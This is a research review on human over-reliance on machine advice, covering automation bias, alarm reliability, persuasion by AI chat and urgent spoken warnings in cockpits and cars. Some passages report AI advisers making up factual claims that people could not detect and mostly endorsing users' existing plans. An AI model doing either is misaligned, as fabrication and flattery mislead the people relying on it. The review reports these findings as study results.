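Heyselaar concludes that people may treat machines socially only while the technology is new to them. As evidence, she notes that researchers found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and later to Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Her division of these technologies into new and familiar seems a little convenient, since text chatbots in 2003 were hardly more familiar than talking navigation systems in 2005. The navigation system and Alexa both spoke and the chatbot did not, so voice could explain that part of the pattern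 just as well as novelty does.

Age seems to matter too. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer responded to computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still did. It suggests that familiarity with computers is the likely cause. But people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so the familiarity would have to start at an early age. Whatever the cause, these results count against an evolved response that everyone shares and fit a learned habit better.

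Some early findings have partly held up. DeAndrea (2026) found in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine* that stereotypes about a task still affected the credibility of AI assistants that seemed very feminine, but not of those that seemed masculine.

Heyselaar's experiment also has a possible flaw, which she acknowledges. People now expect computers to share data, so participants may have been polite to both machines. Both groups' ratings were close to those of the polite group in 1994, which is consistent with this. More importantly, the computer in both experiments was silent and called itself "this computer", because the researchers wanted to avoid suggesting a person. The failed replication is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any computer triggers social habits, but weak evidence about an assistant that laughs and says "I".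 It is still an assumption that people find it socially uncomfortable to disagree with an assistant like that.

Even if people treat a voice as a person, they may not defer to it. People are also responding socially when they argue with colleagues, ignore relatives' advice or hang up on salesmen. Georgia Tech describes experiments by the researcher Scott-Sharoni in which participants became less likely to cooperate with a humanlike agent over time, while cooperation with a robotic one held steady. In a driving simulation, participants did not consistently obey either agent. Perhaps people expect more of an agent that seems human and take its mistakes harder. A social response probably leads to deference only when the persona resembles someone the listener would normally defer to, such as a nurse, so perceived authority would matter more than humanlikeness alone.

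Experiments in which a voice gives wrong answers to quiz questions can show whether people go along with it, but they can't easily show why. The 1994 design could help explain this. An experimenter could give people spoken advice that they have good reason to reject, then ask for their decision either aloud, in reply to the assistant, or privately, on a separate screen they know the assistant can't see. If people find it socially uncomfortable to disagree with a voice, more of them should reject the advice when they answer privately.

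## The view that reliability and workload matter more than voice

People also over-rely on machines that have no voice. In one early experiment on automation bias, the machine's advice appeared as text in the corner of a screen, and people followed it even when accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Voice may therefore at most add to a problem caused mainly by how often the machine has been right before and how much else its user has to do.

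On this view, a person with a stomach ache who accepts an assistant's spoken advice about an antacid would also have accepted it in writing, because the assistant's last twenty answers seemed fine and the person has dinner to cook.

### Following a message on a screen

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events on the screen and recommended a response.

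The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with no aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with the aid missed 2.44, or 41%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. One student followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

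Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain this very well. The students followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was about 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it made about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than roughly 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming students kept responding to it the same way.

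Experience doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance on automation. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots in simulated flights missed problems the automation failed to report and also acted on its false alerts. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence for their decision that had never appeared.

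Politeness is unlikely to be the main reason people over-rely on text advice. A defender of the social view could argue that text can trigger social habits too, since people in a 1994 experiment were polite to a silent computer. But Heyselaar did not find this politeness when she repeated the experiment, while experiments from 2026 confirm that people still over-rely on text.

### Attention and complacency

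In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both depend heavily on attention. Complacency here means checking a machine less than one should because it seems to be working. A busy person can't watch everything, and a machine that has worked well so far seems safe to check less. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person checks it even less.

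Parasuraman and Manzey drew part of their evidence from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people supervised an automated engine monitor in a flight simulation. Those who also had to fly and manage fuel missed many of the monitor's failures, especially if its reliability had stayed constant, while those with no other tasks caught nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also noted that people can look straight at contradictory information without taking it in.

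Users have less incentive to check a more reliable machine because each mistake takes longer to find. Suppose it takes five seconds to check an answer. A user who checks everything spends, on average, 50 seconds for each mistake caught if the machine is right 90% of the time, and more than eight minutes if it is right 99% of the time. Checking less is then a sensible way to save time on trivial questions, but it is dangerous if one of the rare mistakes concerns a serious condition such as appendicitis.

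The results from Skitka's students don't fit the attention account neatly. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the symbol closer to its target than students without it, but they didn't. They also didn't find the work any easier. They may not have used the spare attention for anything, or the aid may have taken up as much attention as it saved.

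Alberdi et al. (2009) make the more basic complaint that the word "over-reliance" can hide several different mechanisms. They studied people using computer alerts in health care and warn that usual responses such as more training don't address every cause. A nurse who never looked at a chart because no alert appeared needs different help from one who looked but trusted the computer over their own judgment. A voice might affect the second nurse much more than the first.

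Workload also makes it hard to measure the effect of voice in everyday use. People tend to talk to an assistant when their hands or eyes are busy, for example while driving or cooking. If a company found that its users questioned spoken answers less often than written ones, the cause might be the voice or the other task the users were doing.

### False alarms and misses

The claim about reliability rests largely on alarm research, particularly Meyer's idea that false alarms should make people comply less when an alarm sounds, while misses should make them rely less on its silence as a sign that all is well.

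Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student steered a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if the reading left its safe range. The reading left that range in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

One group worked without help, and a second had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. One caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had responded correctly.

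| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms that were true | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Silences that were safe | 8 of 8 (100%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |
| Average time to respond to a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Students responded to a true alarm | 93% | 100% |
| Students responded to a false alarm | 35% | None occurred |
| Students did nothing in a safe silence | 92% | 82% |
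| Students did nothing when the alarm missed a failure | None occurred | 5% |

The two alarms were equally accurate, but one tended to give false alarms and the other tended to miss failures. Students who had heard many false alarms took more than four times as long to act on a true one, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded to it at once and watched the gauge closely the rest of the time, so they overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

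Every group with an alarm in this experiment heard the same synthetic voice say the word "one". The large difference in response time therefore came from the alarm's record and what the students knew about it. This is good evidence that reliability matters, but it can't show that reliability matters more than voice, because Dixon and colleagues never changed the voice.

Compliance and reliance were also only partly separate. Misses did not affect compliance, but false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system steered worse than those with a perfect alarm even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suspect that a false alarm is so noticeable that it damages trust in the whole system. Each group had only about eight students, so the estimated effect sizes are rough.

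An eye-tracking experiment fits this explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared perfect alerts with alerts that were 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. But student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment on cockpit traffic displays, did better at their flying task as false alarms became more common. They complied with the alerts less, so perhaps they had more attention left for flying. Researchers agree that false alarms reduce compliance, but their other effects seem to depend on the task.

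For a conversational assistant, a false alarm would be a needless suggestion to see a doctor, and a miss would be reassurance when something is wrong. If the alarm research carries over, people will soon ignore an assistant that sends them to the doctor for every stomach ache, however urgent it sounds. Misses should make people check more, but only if they find out about them, and someone whose pain goes away by itself may never learn that the reassurance was unfounded.

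### Advice without feedback

Dixon's students saw the screen flash red whenever they made a mistake, but people who ask an AI for advice rarely get such feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them in writing with an adviser and could change their answers. In the main comparison, the adviser was an AI that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one in the early conversations.

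When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which AI to believe. The helpful one persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so the unhelpful AI's record did not make them more resistant to it. Participants tended to trust the AI at first and to trust it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

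A machine's actual reliability can't affect people who have no way to observe it, which is a problem for the view that reliability matters most. They have to go by something else, such as how good the argument seems or how well other AI systems have served them. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that a written conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. So how an adviser presents its advice can make a difference even without a voice, and a voice could be one more part of the presentation.

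### The disappearance of "I don't know"

An adviser can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline any of them. Some could see a short written answer from an AI model. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

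In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. About a tenth of the requests to the AI failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved in advance. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

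| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI on request, confidence ratings (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminders about payment (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
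| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people who had AI answered more questions than people who didn't, but got only about a third as many right. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

Payment helped only a little. People asked for the AI's answer slightly less often. When the screen kept reminding them of the stakes, for example, they asked on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They also got more answers right, but in every experiment they remained far less willing to decline to answer than people without AI.

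Under the payment rule, declining a question costs nothing, and answering one earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, an average loss of about three cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, an average loss of about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But nobody told the participants how accurate the model was, and people who are used to AI being right about films had some reason to believe it. Several of the stronger models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show how far people will follow an AI whose mistakes they can't see, and a more reliable AI might have a different effect on their willingness to decline.

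Marcoccia and colleagues report that Shaw and Nave found something similar in another set of 2026 experiments, which secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

### Persuasion in writing

Text can also change what people think about questions with no agreed answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it in a written chat with an AI or a person, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than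 a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

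If the volume of information is what persuades people, a spoken AI should be less persuasive per minute than a written one, unless something about the voice makes up for it. An average reader gets through 294 words in about 75 seconds, whereas a voice speaking 160 words a minute takes 110 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. They cite evidence that video makes political messages slightly more persuasive, but it is unclear whether this applies to a spoken conversation with an AI.

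A further experiment measured donations, because attitudes to policy aren't the same as deference. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political attitudes also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

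### High trust and unchanged behaviour

Maier, Wong and colleagues also studied donations in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), but got a very different result. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision in writing with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a third group had no adviser.

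People rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human ones, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found the AI's advice more convincing by almost the same amount. But the average gift did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a person (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40).

The two donation results are less contradictory than they look, because Hackenburg's AI was told to raise money and Maier's was told only to give advice. Maier's AI mostly went along with what people already wanted, endorsing their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When advisers did suggest an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times.

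This experiment wasn't a strong test of deference. If two advisers recommend the same thing, people can follow both equally and still trust one much more. If an adviser recommends the amount someone already had in mind, the weight of advice can't be calculated, because the distance between the first answer and the advice is zero. A better test would have both advisers recommend £80 to someone who planned to give £20.

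The result is still a good reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of deference. People who thought their adviser had agreed with them more also tended to find it less manipulative, so a favourable rating may partly reflect people's pleasure at being told they were right. The same caution applies to research on voice, because a voice might raise trust without changing people's decisions.

### The limit of the argument

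In experiments with text, people over-relied on AI advice without hearing a voice, but a voice could still make this worse.

In some of these experiments, a voice could also have increased deference only slightly. With a written answer available, Marcoccia's unpaid participants declined only 1% to 6% of the questions, so a voice could have lowered that figure by six percentage points at most. Advice that people accept about half the time would make a fairer test, because acceptance could then rise or fall by a lot. The unhelpful AI in Jones's experiments, which persuaded people 48% of the time when they had no feedback, would be a good candidate.

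Sound may also affect attention directly. People can read a message on a screen when it suits them, but they can't easily avoid hearing a spoken one. The experiment on cockpit traffic displays found some evidence that audible alerts interrupted pilots' tasks as false alerts became more frequent. If busy people rely too much on AI advice because they can't spare the attention to check it, an assistant that talks while they are trying to think could make the problem worse, even if its voice doesn't make it seem more trustworthy or human.

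Researchers could test this view by giving some users regular feedback on an assistant's mistakes and changing the assistant's voice for others, while keeping the advice the same for everyone. If reliability matters more than voice, the feedback should have a much larger effect than the new voice on how much wrong advice people accept.

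## Does an urgent tone change what people do?

A change of voice should be most likely to affect behaviour in urgent warnings, because the listener has little time to think, the right action is usually clear, and designers know how to make speech sound urgent. But most of the research behind urgency mapping relied on ratings, which don't measure whether people act.

### Ratings of spoken requests

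Self-driving cars sometimes need the person in the driver's seat to take over. In *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) played recordings of such requests to 2,669 people from 95 countries. Each person heard ten of the 140 recordings and rated how urgent, commanding, pleasant and easy to understand each one was on a five-point scale.

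The phrase "Take over, please" sounded more urgent when spoken faster in all six synthetic voices. When the researchers kept the delivery the same and changed the words, "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" sounded most urgent, and "Could you please take over?" least urgent.

Across the 14 phrases tested, average urgency had a correlation of 0.92 with how commanding a phrase sounded and −0.72 with how pleasant it was. Correlations between averages tend to be stronger than those in individual listeners. Still, a designer who picks more urgent wording will usually get a phrase that sounds more commanding and less pleasant.

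Shouting had a similar drawback. One voice had both an ordinary version and one shouted from a distance. The shouted version scored higher for urgency (3.34, against 2.95), but it was the least pleasant of the six voices and the hardest to understand, perhaps because the recording was also much quieter.

The participants were sitting at computers and had no vehicle to take over. Bazilinskyy and de Winter did not measure response times, and they caution that a driver in heavy traffic might react differently.

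### Faster reactions

According to Bazilinskyy and de Winter, Politis and colleagues found that participants responded 1.3 seconds faster to an urgent request ("Danger! Collision imminent; You have control!") than to less urgent ones such as "Warning! GPS signal weak; Want to take over?" A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 40 metres in that time.

This difference can't all be attributed to tone, because the messages also differed in wording and length. The actor recorded the urgent message as if someone she loved were in danger, and the other as if she were chatting with a friend. The urgent recording was also louder and higher-pitched. The urgent message was a statement that the driver had control, while the other was a question, which people naturally take longer to answer. The urgent recording lasted 2.7 seconds and the other 3.8. If timing started when the recording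 did and drivers waited for it to end, length alone would explain 1.1 seconds of the 1.3-second difference.

To separate these influences, an experimenter would need to record both messages in both tones and start timing at an equivalent point in each recording, such as when a listener has just heard enough to know what to do.

Some evidence suggests that sound alone has an effect. Banbury, Tremblay and colleagues (2003), in *Using Auditory Streaming to Reduce Disruption to Serial Memory*, cite two 1995 studies in which people reacted faster to warnings that sounded more urgent. Both studies used tones, so wording couldn't have affected the results, but tones don't resemble an assistant giving advice.

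Playing an alerting tone before a spoken warning can slow people's responses. In 1980, Carol Simpson and Douglas Williams tested the common recommendation to use such a tone in cockpits. Airline pilots flew a simulator with engine noise and radio conversation in the background and heard synthetic voice warnings with or without a tone first. Measured from the first sound, the pilots took longer to respond when there was a tone. The voice alone was enough to get their attention, so the tone only delayed them from hearing what was wrong.

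This seems to count against Patterson's scheme, which played a distinctive sound before a spoken emergency warning. But Simpson and Williams used a synthetic voice from around 1980, which nobody would have mistaken for a colleague or a controller. A modern, lifelike voice might be easier to miss among other voices, so a tone before the warning could be worth the delay.

In a more recent flight simulator experiment, reported in *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed people still or flashing written warnings, with and without a voice prompt. The voice cut the average response time from 1.53 to 1.42 seconds for still warnings and from 1.65 to 1.43 for flashing ones. The researchers' computer model of human attention had predicted savings of about half a second in each case. A fifth of a second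 may matter in a cockpit, but that is the benefit of adding a voice, and an urgent tone might increase it or make no difference.

### Compliance when people have a choice

Safety warnings are a better test than reaction time of whether a voice persuades people to do something they might otherwise skip. Reaction time matters most when people already intend to act.

In 1991, Michael Wogalter and Stephen Young observed how people responded to safety warnings and found that more people complied with spoken warnings than with printed ones. In the laboratory, participants mixed chemicals after being warned to wear a mask and gloves. In a shopping centre, the warning was about a wet floor.

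The most likely reason is that people overlook signs and skim instructions but can't easily avoid hearing a voice. If so, most of the advantage of speech should disappear when someone has asked an assistant a question and is waiting for the answer, because they will notice it whether it is spoken or written. The experiments also compared speech with print rather than an urgent voice with a calm one.

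*Low voice pitch in orally delivered recommendations can increase compliance* (Chan, 2021) reports an experiment with 478 university students in Australia. A recommendation to use hand sanitiser led to more compliance when given in a low-pitched voice than in a high-pitched one. Raising the pitch is a standard way to make speech sound urgent, so making a voice sound more urgent may not make it more persuasive.

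The low voice did not seem to work by sounding more authoritative. Students rated the speaker's authority at an average of 5.22 in the low version and 5.00 in the high version, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps a high voice suits an alarm and a low one suits a recommendation. Using hand sanitiser was good advice during a pandemic, so the result can't show whether a low voice would also make people more likely to follow bad advice.

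### Pilots and collision warnings

Airliners provide a much larger record of how people respond to a machine's commands. They carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, and if it calculates that another aircraft may come too close, a voice in the cockpit tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Because crews train for these commands and the rules require them to obey unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, pilots should comply almost automatically if spoken urgency ever has that effect.

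*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to see how often pilots complied with the commands. There was about one command for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would hear one roughly every eight years. Eight seconds after the command, only 38% of aircraft were climbing or descending at the required rate, and 34% appeared to be doing the opposite of what the system had commanded.

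That method was harsh, because even a pilot who followed international standards exactly would not quite reach the full descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute in eight seconds. The standards give a pilot five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach that rate. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when the command came would need about 11 seconds in total.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) therefore added a second method to check whether the aircraft was doing as much as a prompt pilot could have achieved by then. They applied both methods to 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds, and to the subset that lasted at least 12 seconds.

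| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Original method** | | |
| Followed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| **Method allowing for reaction time** | | |
| Followed | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction, but too slow or too weak | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| No response, wrong direction or excessive | 13.6% | 17.9% |

By the fairer method, about 86% of crews were at least moving the right way after eight seconds, although many weren't moving fast enough. Compliance was worst for commands to climb or descend, at no more than 33% by either method. Radar measures this imperfectly because it updates only every few seconds and the tracking software estimates some of the movement. Recordings from the aircraft would be better, but airlines rarely share them.

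Pilots report following commands more often than the radar figures show. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, summarises 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries and estimates that crews did not follow about 11% of commands. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a pilot who climbed too gently would probably remember having followed the command. If those weak responses count as compliance, the radar figure for non-compliance after eight seconds falls to about 14%.

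The most common reason pilots gave for not following a command, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15% the command ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. The survey's analysts judged that about 38% of the refusals might have been legitimate, but they did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

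Pilots who rely on their own eyes over a collision-avoidance command are checking the machine, as people are supposed to do, but they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The other crew may also be following a matching command that relies on both crews complying. In November 2011, a Finnair crew kept descending despite a command to climb, and reported that they could see the other aircraft throughout. The other crew had obeyed their own command to descend and then had to reverse into a climb.

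A human voice can also contradict the system's. In June 2011, a Hahn Air crew over Switzerland heard the system's command to climb but followed an air traffic controller's clearance to descend. They passed 0.6 nautical miles from an Airbus, with only 50 feet of vertical separation. Both pilots were experienced managers at the company, and investigators could not explain the decision. One unexplained incident can't establish that the pilots deferred to the controller because he or she was a person.

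Airline pilots in a simulator complied better than the radar figures suggest. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), crews complied fully in 68% of runs. On average, they were in compliance for 96.6% of the time a command lasted, so many of the failures must have been brief. The researchers had urged the pilots to use their best judgement, which may have encouraged some to depart from the commands. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

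Much of the effort to improve compliance focuses on things other than the voice. Michalski and Drozdowski want airlines to monitor crews and tell them how they performed. Airbus recommends autopilot and flight-director functions that help crews carry out the command. None of these studies varied the voice, so the effect of a more urgent one is a guess. It might speed up some of the weak responses, but it would probably have little effect on a pilot who can see another aircraft and believes the system is wrong.

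### The costs of sounding urgent

Unpleasant warnings can backfire because annoyed users may ignore them or switch them off. Suppose 80% of drivers respond to a calm warning and 95% respond to an urgent one. If more than about 16% of drivers disable the urgent one because it irritates them, the calm one protects more people.

Urgent messages do not always irritate people. In *Language-based multimodal displays for the handover of control in autonomous cars* (2015), Politis and colleagues found that participants recognised how urgent the messages were and reported little annoyance overall. But participants in a short experiment hear each message only a few times. A driver who hears "Danger!" every morning may be less patient, particularly if most of the warnings are false alarms.

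Speech can also make it harder to think. Banbury and colleagues had 20 students listen to a longitude and a latitude, ten digits in all, and remember them for ten seconds before writing them down. During those ten seconds, a voice repeated a warning such as "Engine fail". The students knew to ignore it, but they remembered fewer digits in the right order than in silence, whichever version of the warning they heard.

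Playing the warnings more quietly would not have solved the problem. Earlier experiments found that irrelevant speech is about as disruptive at 48 decibels as at 76, and most found that people don't get used to it. Banbury and colleagues had some success playing the first syllable of each warning from the left, the second from the centre and the third from the right. When the warnings also played fast enough, listeners heard three separate streams and remembered more digits, though still fewer than in silence. But splitting the warnings also made them harder to understand and less urgent.

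People often need this kind of memory to check advice. For example, someone comparing an assistant's recommended dose with the figures on a packet has to hold several numbers in mind, which is harder while the assistant is still talking. However, the students heard warnings unrelated to their task, and advice about the task itself could be less disruptive.

### From commands to advice

A pilot who hears "Climb" has rehearsed the response and mostly has to carry it out quickly and accurately, while someone who asks an assistant about a stomach ache first has to decide whether the advice is good.

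Whether to check the advice before acting depends on what the check costs. If it would reliably catch a mistake, it is worth making when

p × E > D

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, E is the harm from following wrong advice, and D is the harm from the delay. For a pilot close to a mountain, D is enormous and E is small. For someone deciding whether to take an antacid, D may be ten minutes on the telephone to a nurse, while E could include a burst appendix. Even if p is only 5%, the call is worth making.

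An urgent tone suggests that D is large. This is useful in a flood or a fire, but it gives the listener no information about p or E. People may mistake urgency for confidence and conclude that the advice is likely to be right. An assistant could have very good reason to say that chest pain needs immediate attention and still be wrong about which pill to take in the meantime.

Judging by the cockpit research, an urgent voice from an AI assistant will probably get a faster response from people who already know what to do and are willing to do it. The research gives little reason to assume that urgency will persuade someone who has grounds for doubt, since even trained pilots sometimes act on what they see instead of what they hear. Chan's result suggests that a low, unhurried voice may be better at getting people to follow a recommendation. If that holds for wrong advice too, a calm assistant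 could cause more over-reliance than an alarming one.

To settle this, an experiment would need to vary the tone of the advice independently of whether it is correct. One speaker could record 40 pieces of advice, 20 right and 20 wrong, reading each one in both an urgent and a calm tone with the same wording. Each participant would hear every item once, in a randomly chosen tone, and could accept it, reject it or take time to look it up. Participants would earn money for good decisions, and delay would reduce their earnings on only half of the items, so that urgency was sometimes justified.

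The researchers would then compare how often people accepted right and wrong advice in each tone, to see whether urgency made them better judges or only more compliant. They would also count how often people looked something up, to see whether urgency worked by discouraging checks. If people accept 40% of wrong advice in a calm voice, the researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong advice in each tone, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. With several judgements from each participant, a few hundred people would probably be enough.

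## Does the speaker's gender matter?

People in aviation used to say that a woman's voice was best for cockpit warnings because pilots could pick it out from the radio chatter. That was plausible while nearly everyone on the radio was a man, since a voice is easier to follow when its pitch differs from those around it. As more women entered aviation, scientists working for Canada's armed forces decided to test the belief again.

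### Warnings in quiet and in noise

Arrabito (2009), in *Effects of Talker Sex and Voice Style of Verbal Cockpit Warnings*, had a male and a female actor record cockpit warnings in a monotone, an urgent voice and a whisper. Listeners identified each warning while doing a visual task. In quiet conditions, they identified the monotone and urgent versions fastest, and neither the speaker's sex nor the listener's made a difference.

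In a second experiment, Arrabito added a babble of voices to imitate radio traffic. This time, both men and women were fastest and most accurate when the male actor gave the warning in a monotone or an urgent voice. This result contradicts the old belief. But Defence Research and Development Canada quotes Arrabito as warning that one study can't establish which type of voice is better.

Another reason for caution is that the experiment had only one speaker of each sex, and some people are easier to understand than others. Even if men and women were equally clear on average, a man and a woman picked at random would typically differ in clarity by about 1.1 times the standard deviation among speakers. Testing more listeners would measure the gap between these two actors more precisely, but it couldn't show that their sex caused it.

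*The use of male or female voices in warnings systems* (Edworthy, Hellier and Rivers, 2003) attributes such differences to acoustics rather than gender. Noise masks speech most when the two share frequencies, so a voice that is clear over engine rumble may be hard to hear among other voices. This could explain why Bazilinskyy and de Winter's online listeners, unlike Arrabito's, found a female voice easier to understand than a male one in loud background noise. If acoustics are the cause, designers need to test each voice in the noise where people will hear it.

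In most of the earlier studies that Bazilinskyy and de Winter review, listeners gave the same words similar urgency ratings whether a man or a woman spoke them. But listeners found a male voice more urgent in Park and Jang's study and in Jang's 2007 study.

This is odd, because raising a voice's pitch usually makes it sound more urgent. By Park and Jang's own formula, a voice at 210 hertz, the middle of the usual range for women, should sound about 50% more urgent than one at 132 hertz, the middle of the range for men. Perhaps listeners judge pitch against what is normal for the speaker, since a man sounds strained at 210 hertz and a woman sounds relaxed. If so, a designer can make a voice sound more urgent by raising it above its usual pitch, but not by replacing a man's voice with a woman's.

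Speakers with lower voices may seem more authoritative. In *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, an online election experiment, voters saw candidates with lower voices as more competent and trustworthy. When both candidates were women, their policies had to differ more to cancel out this bias.

So the voice that pilots hear best may not sound the most urgent or the most competent. For an assistant, it matters more whether the voice's apparent gender affects how much people trust the answer and whether they follow it.

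### Voices that give medical advice

Goodman built the four medical advisers from two of Amazon's synthetic voices: a younger man, an older man, a younger woman and an older woman. To make a voice sound older, Goodman slowed it by 15%, lowered its pitch by 12% and added a slight tremble. For each written case, the voice picked one of three possible diagnoses before giving its recommendation. Each voice handled two emergencies, two cases that called for an appointment and two that people could treat at home.

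Participants trusted the younger male voice more than the older male voice or the younger female voice. But voice had only a small effect on trust and on intentions to rely on the advice, and Goodman found no consistent bias by gender or age.

Even the small preference for the younger man may have had nothing to do with his voice. Each voice always gave its own six recommendations, and his six may have been more convincing. Goodman gave every voice the same mix of urgent and minor cases, which makes a large difference between the sets less likely, but rotating the voices across the cases would have ruled out this explanation.

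Goodman had expected people to trust the female voices more, partly because two earlier studies of spoken advice had found this. Goodman and Mayhorn (2023) varied the apparent gender and pitch of voices that gave guidance on medication. People found the female voice more benevolent, and this seems to have led them to trust it more. Watkins (2021) also found more trust in female voices, among people who got spoken help with managing diabetes. In an older study, Pak and colleagues (2014) gave people written diabetes advice next to a picture of the adviser, and people trusted the male advisers more.

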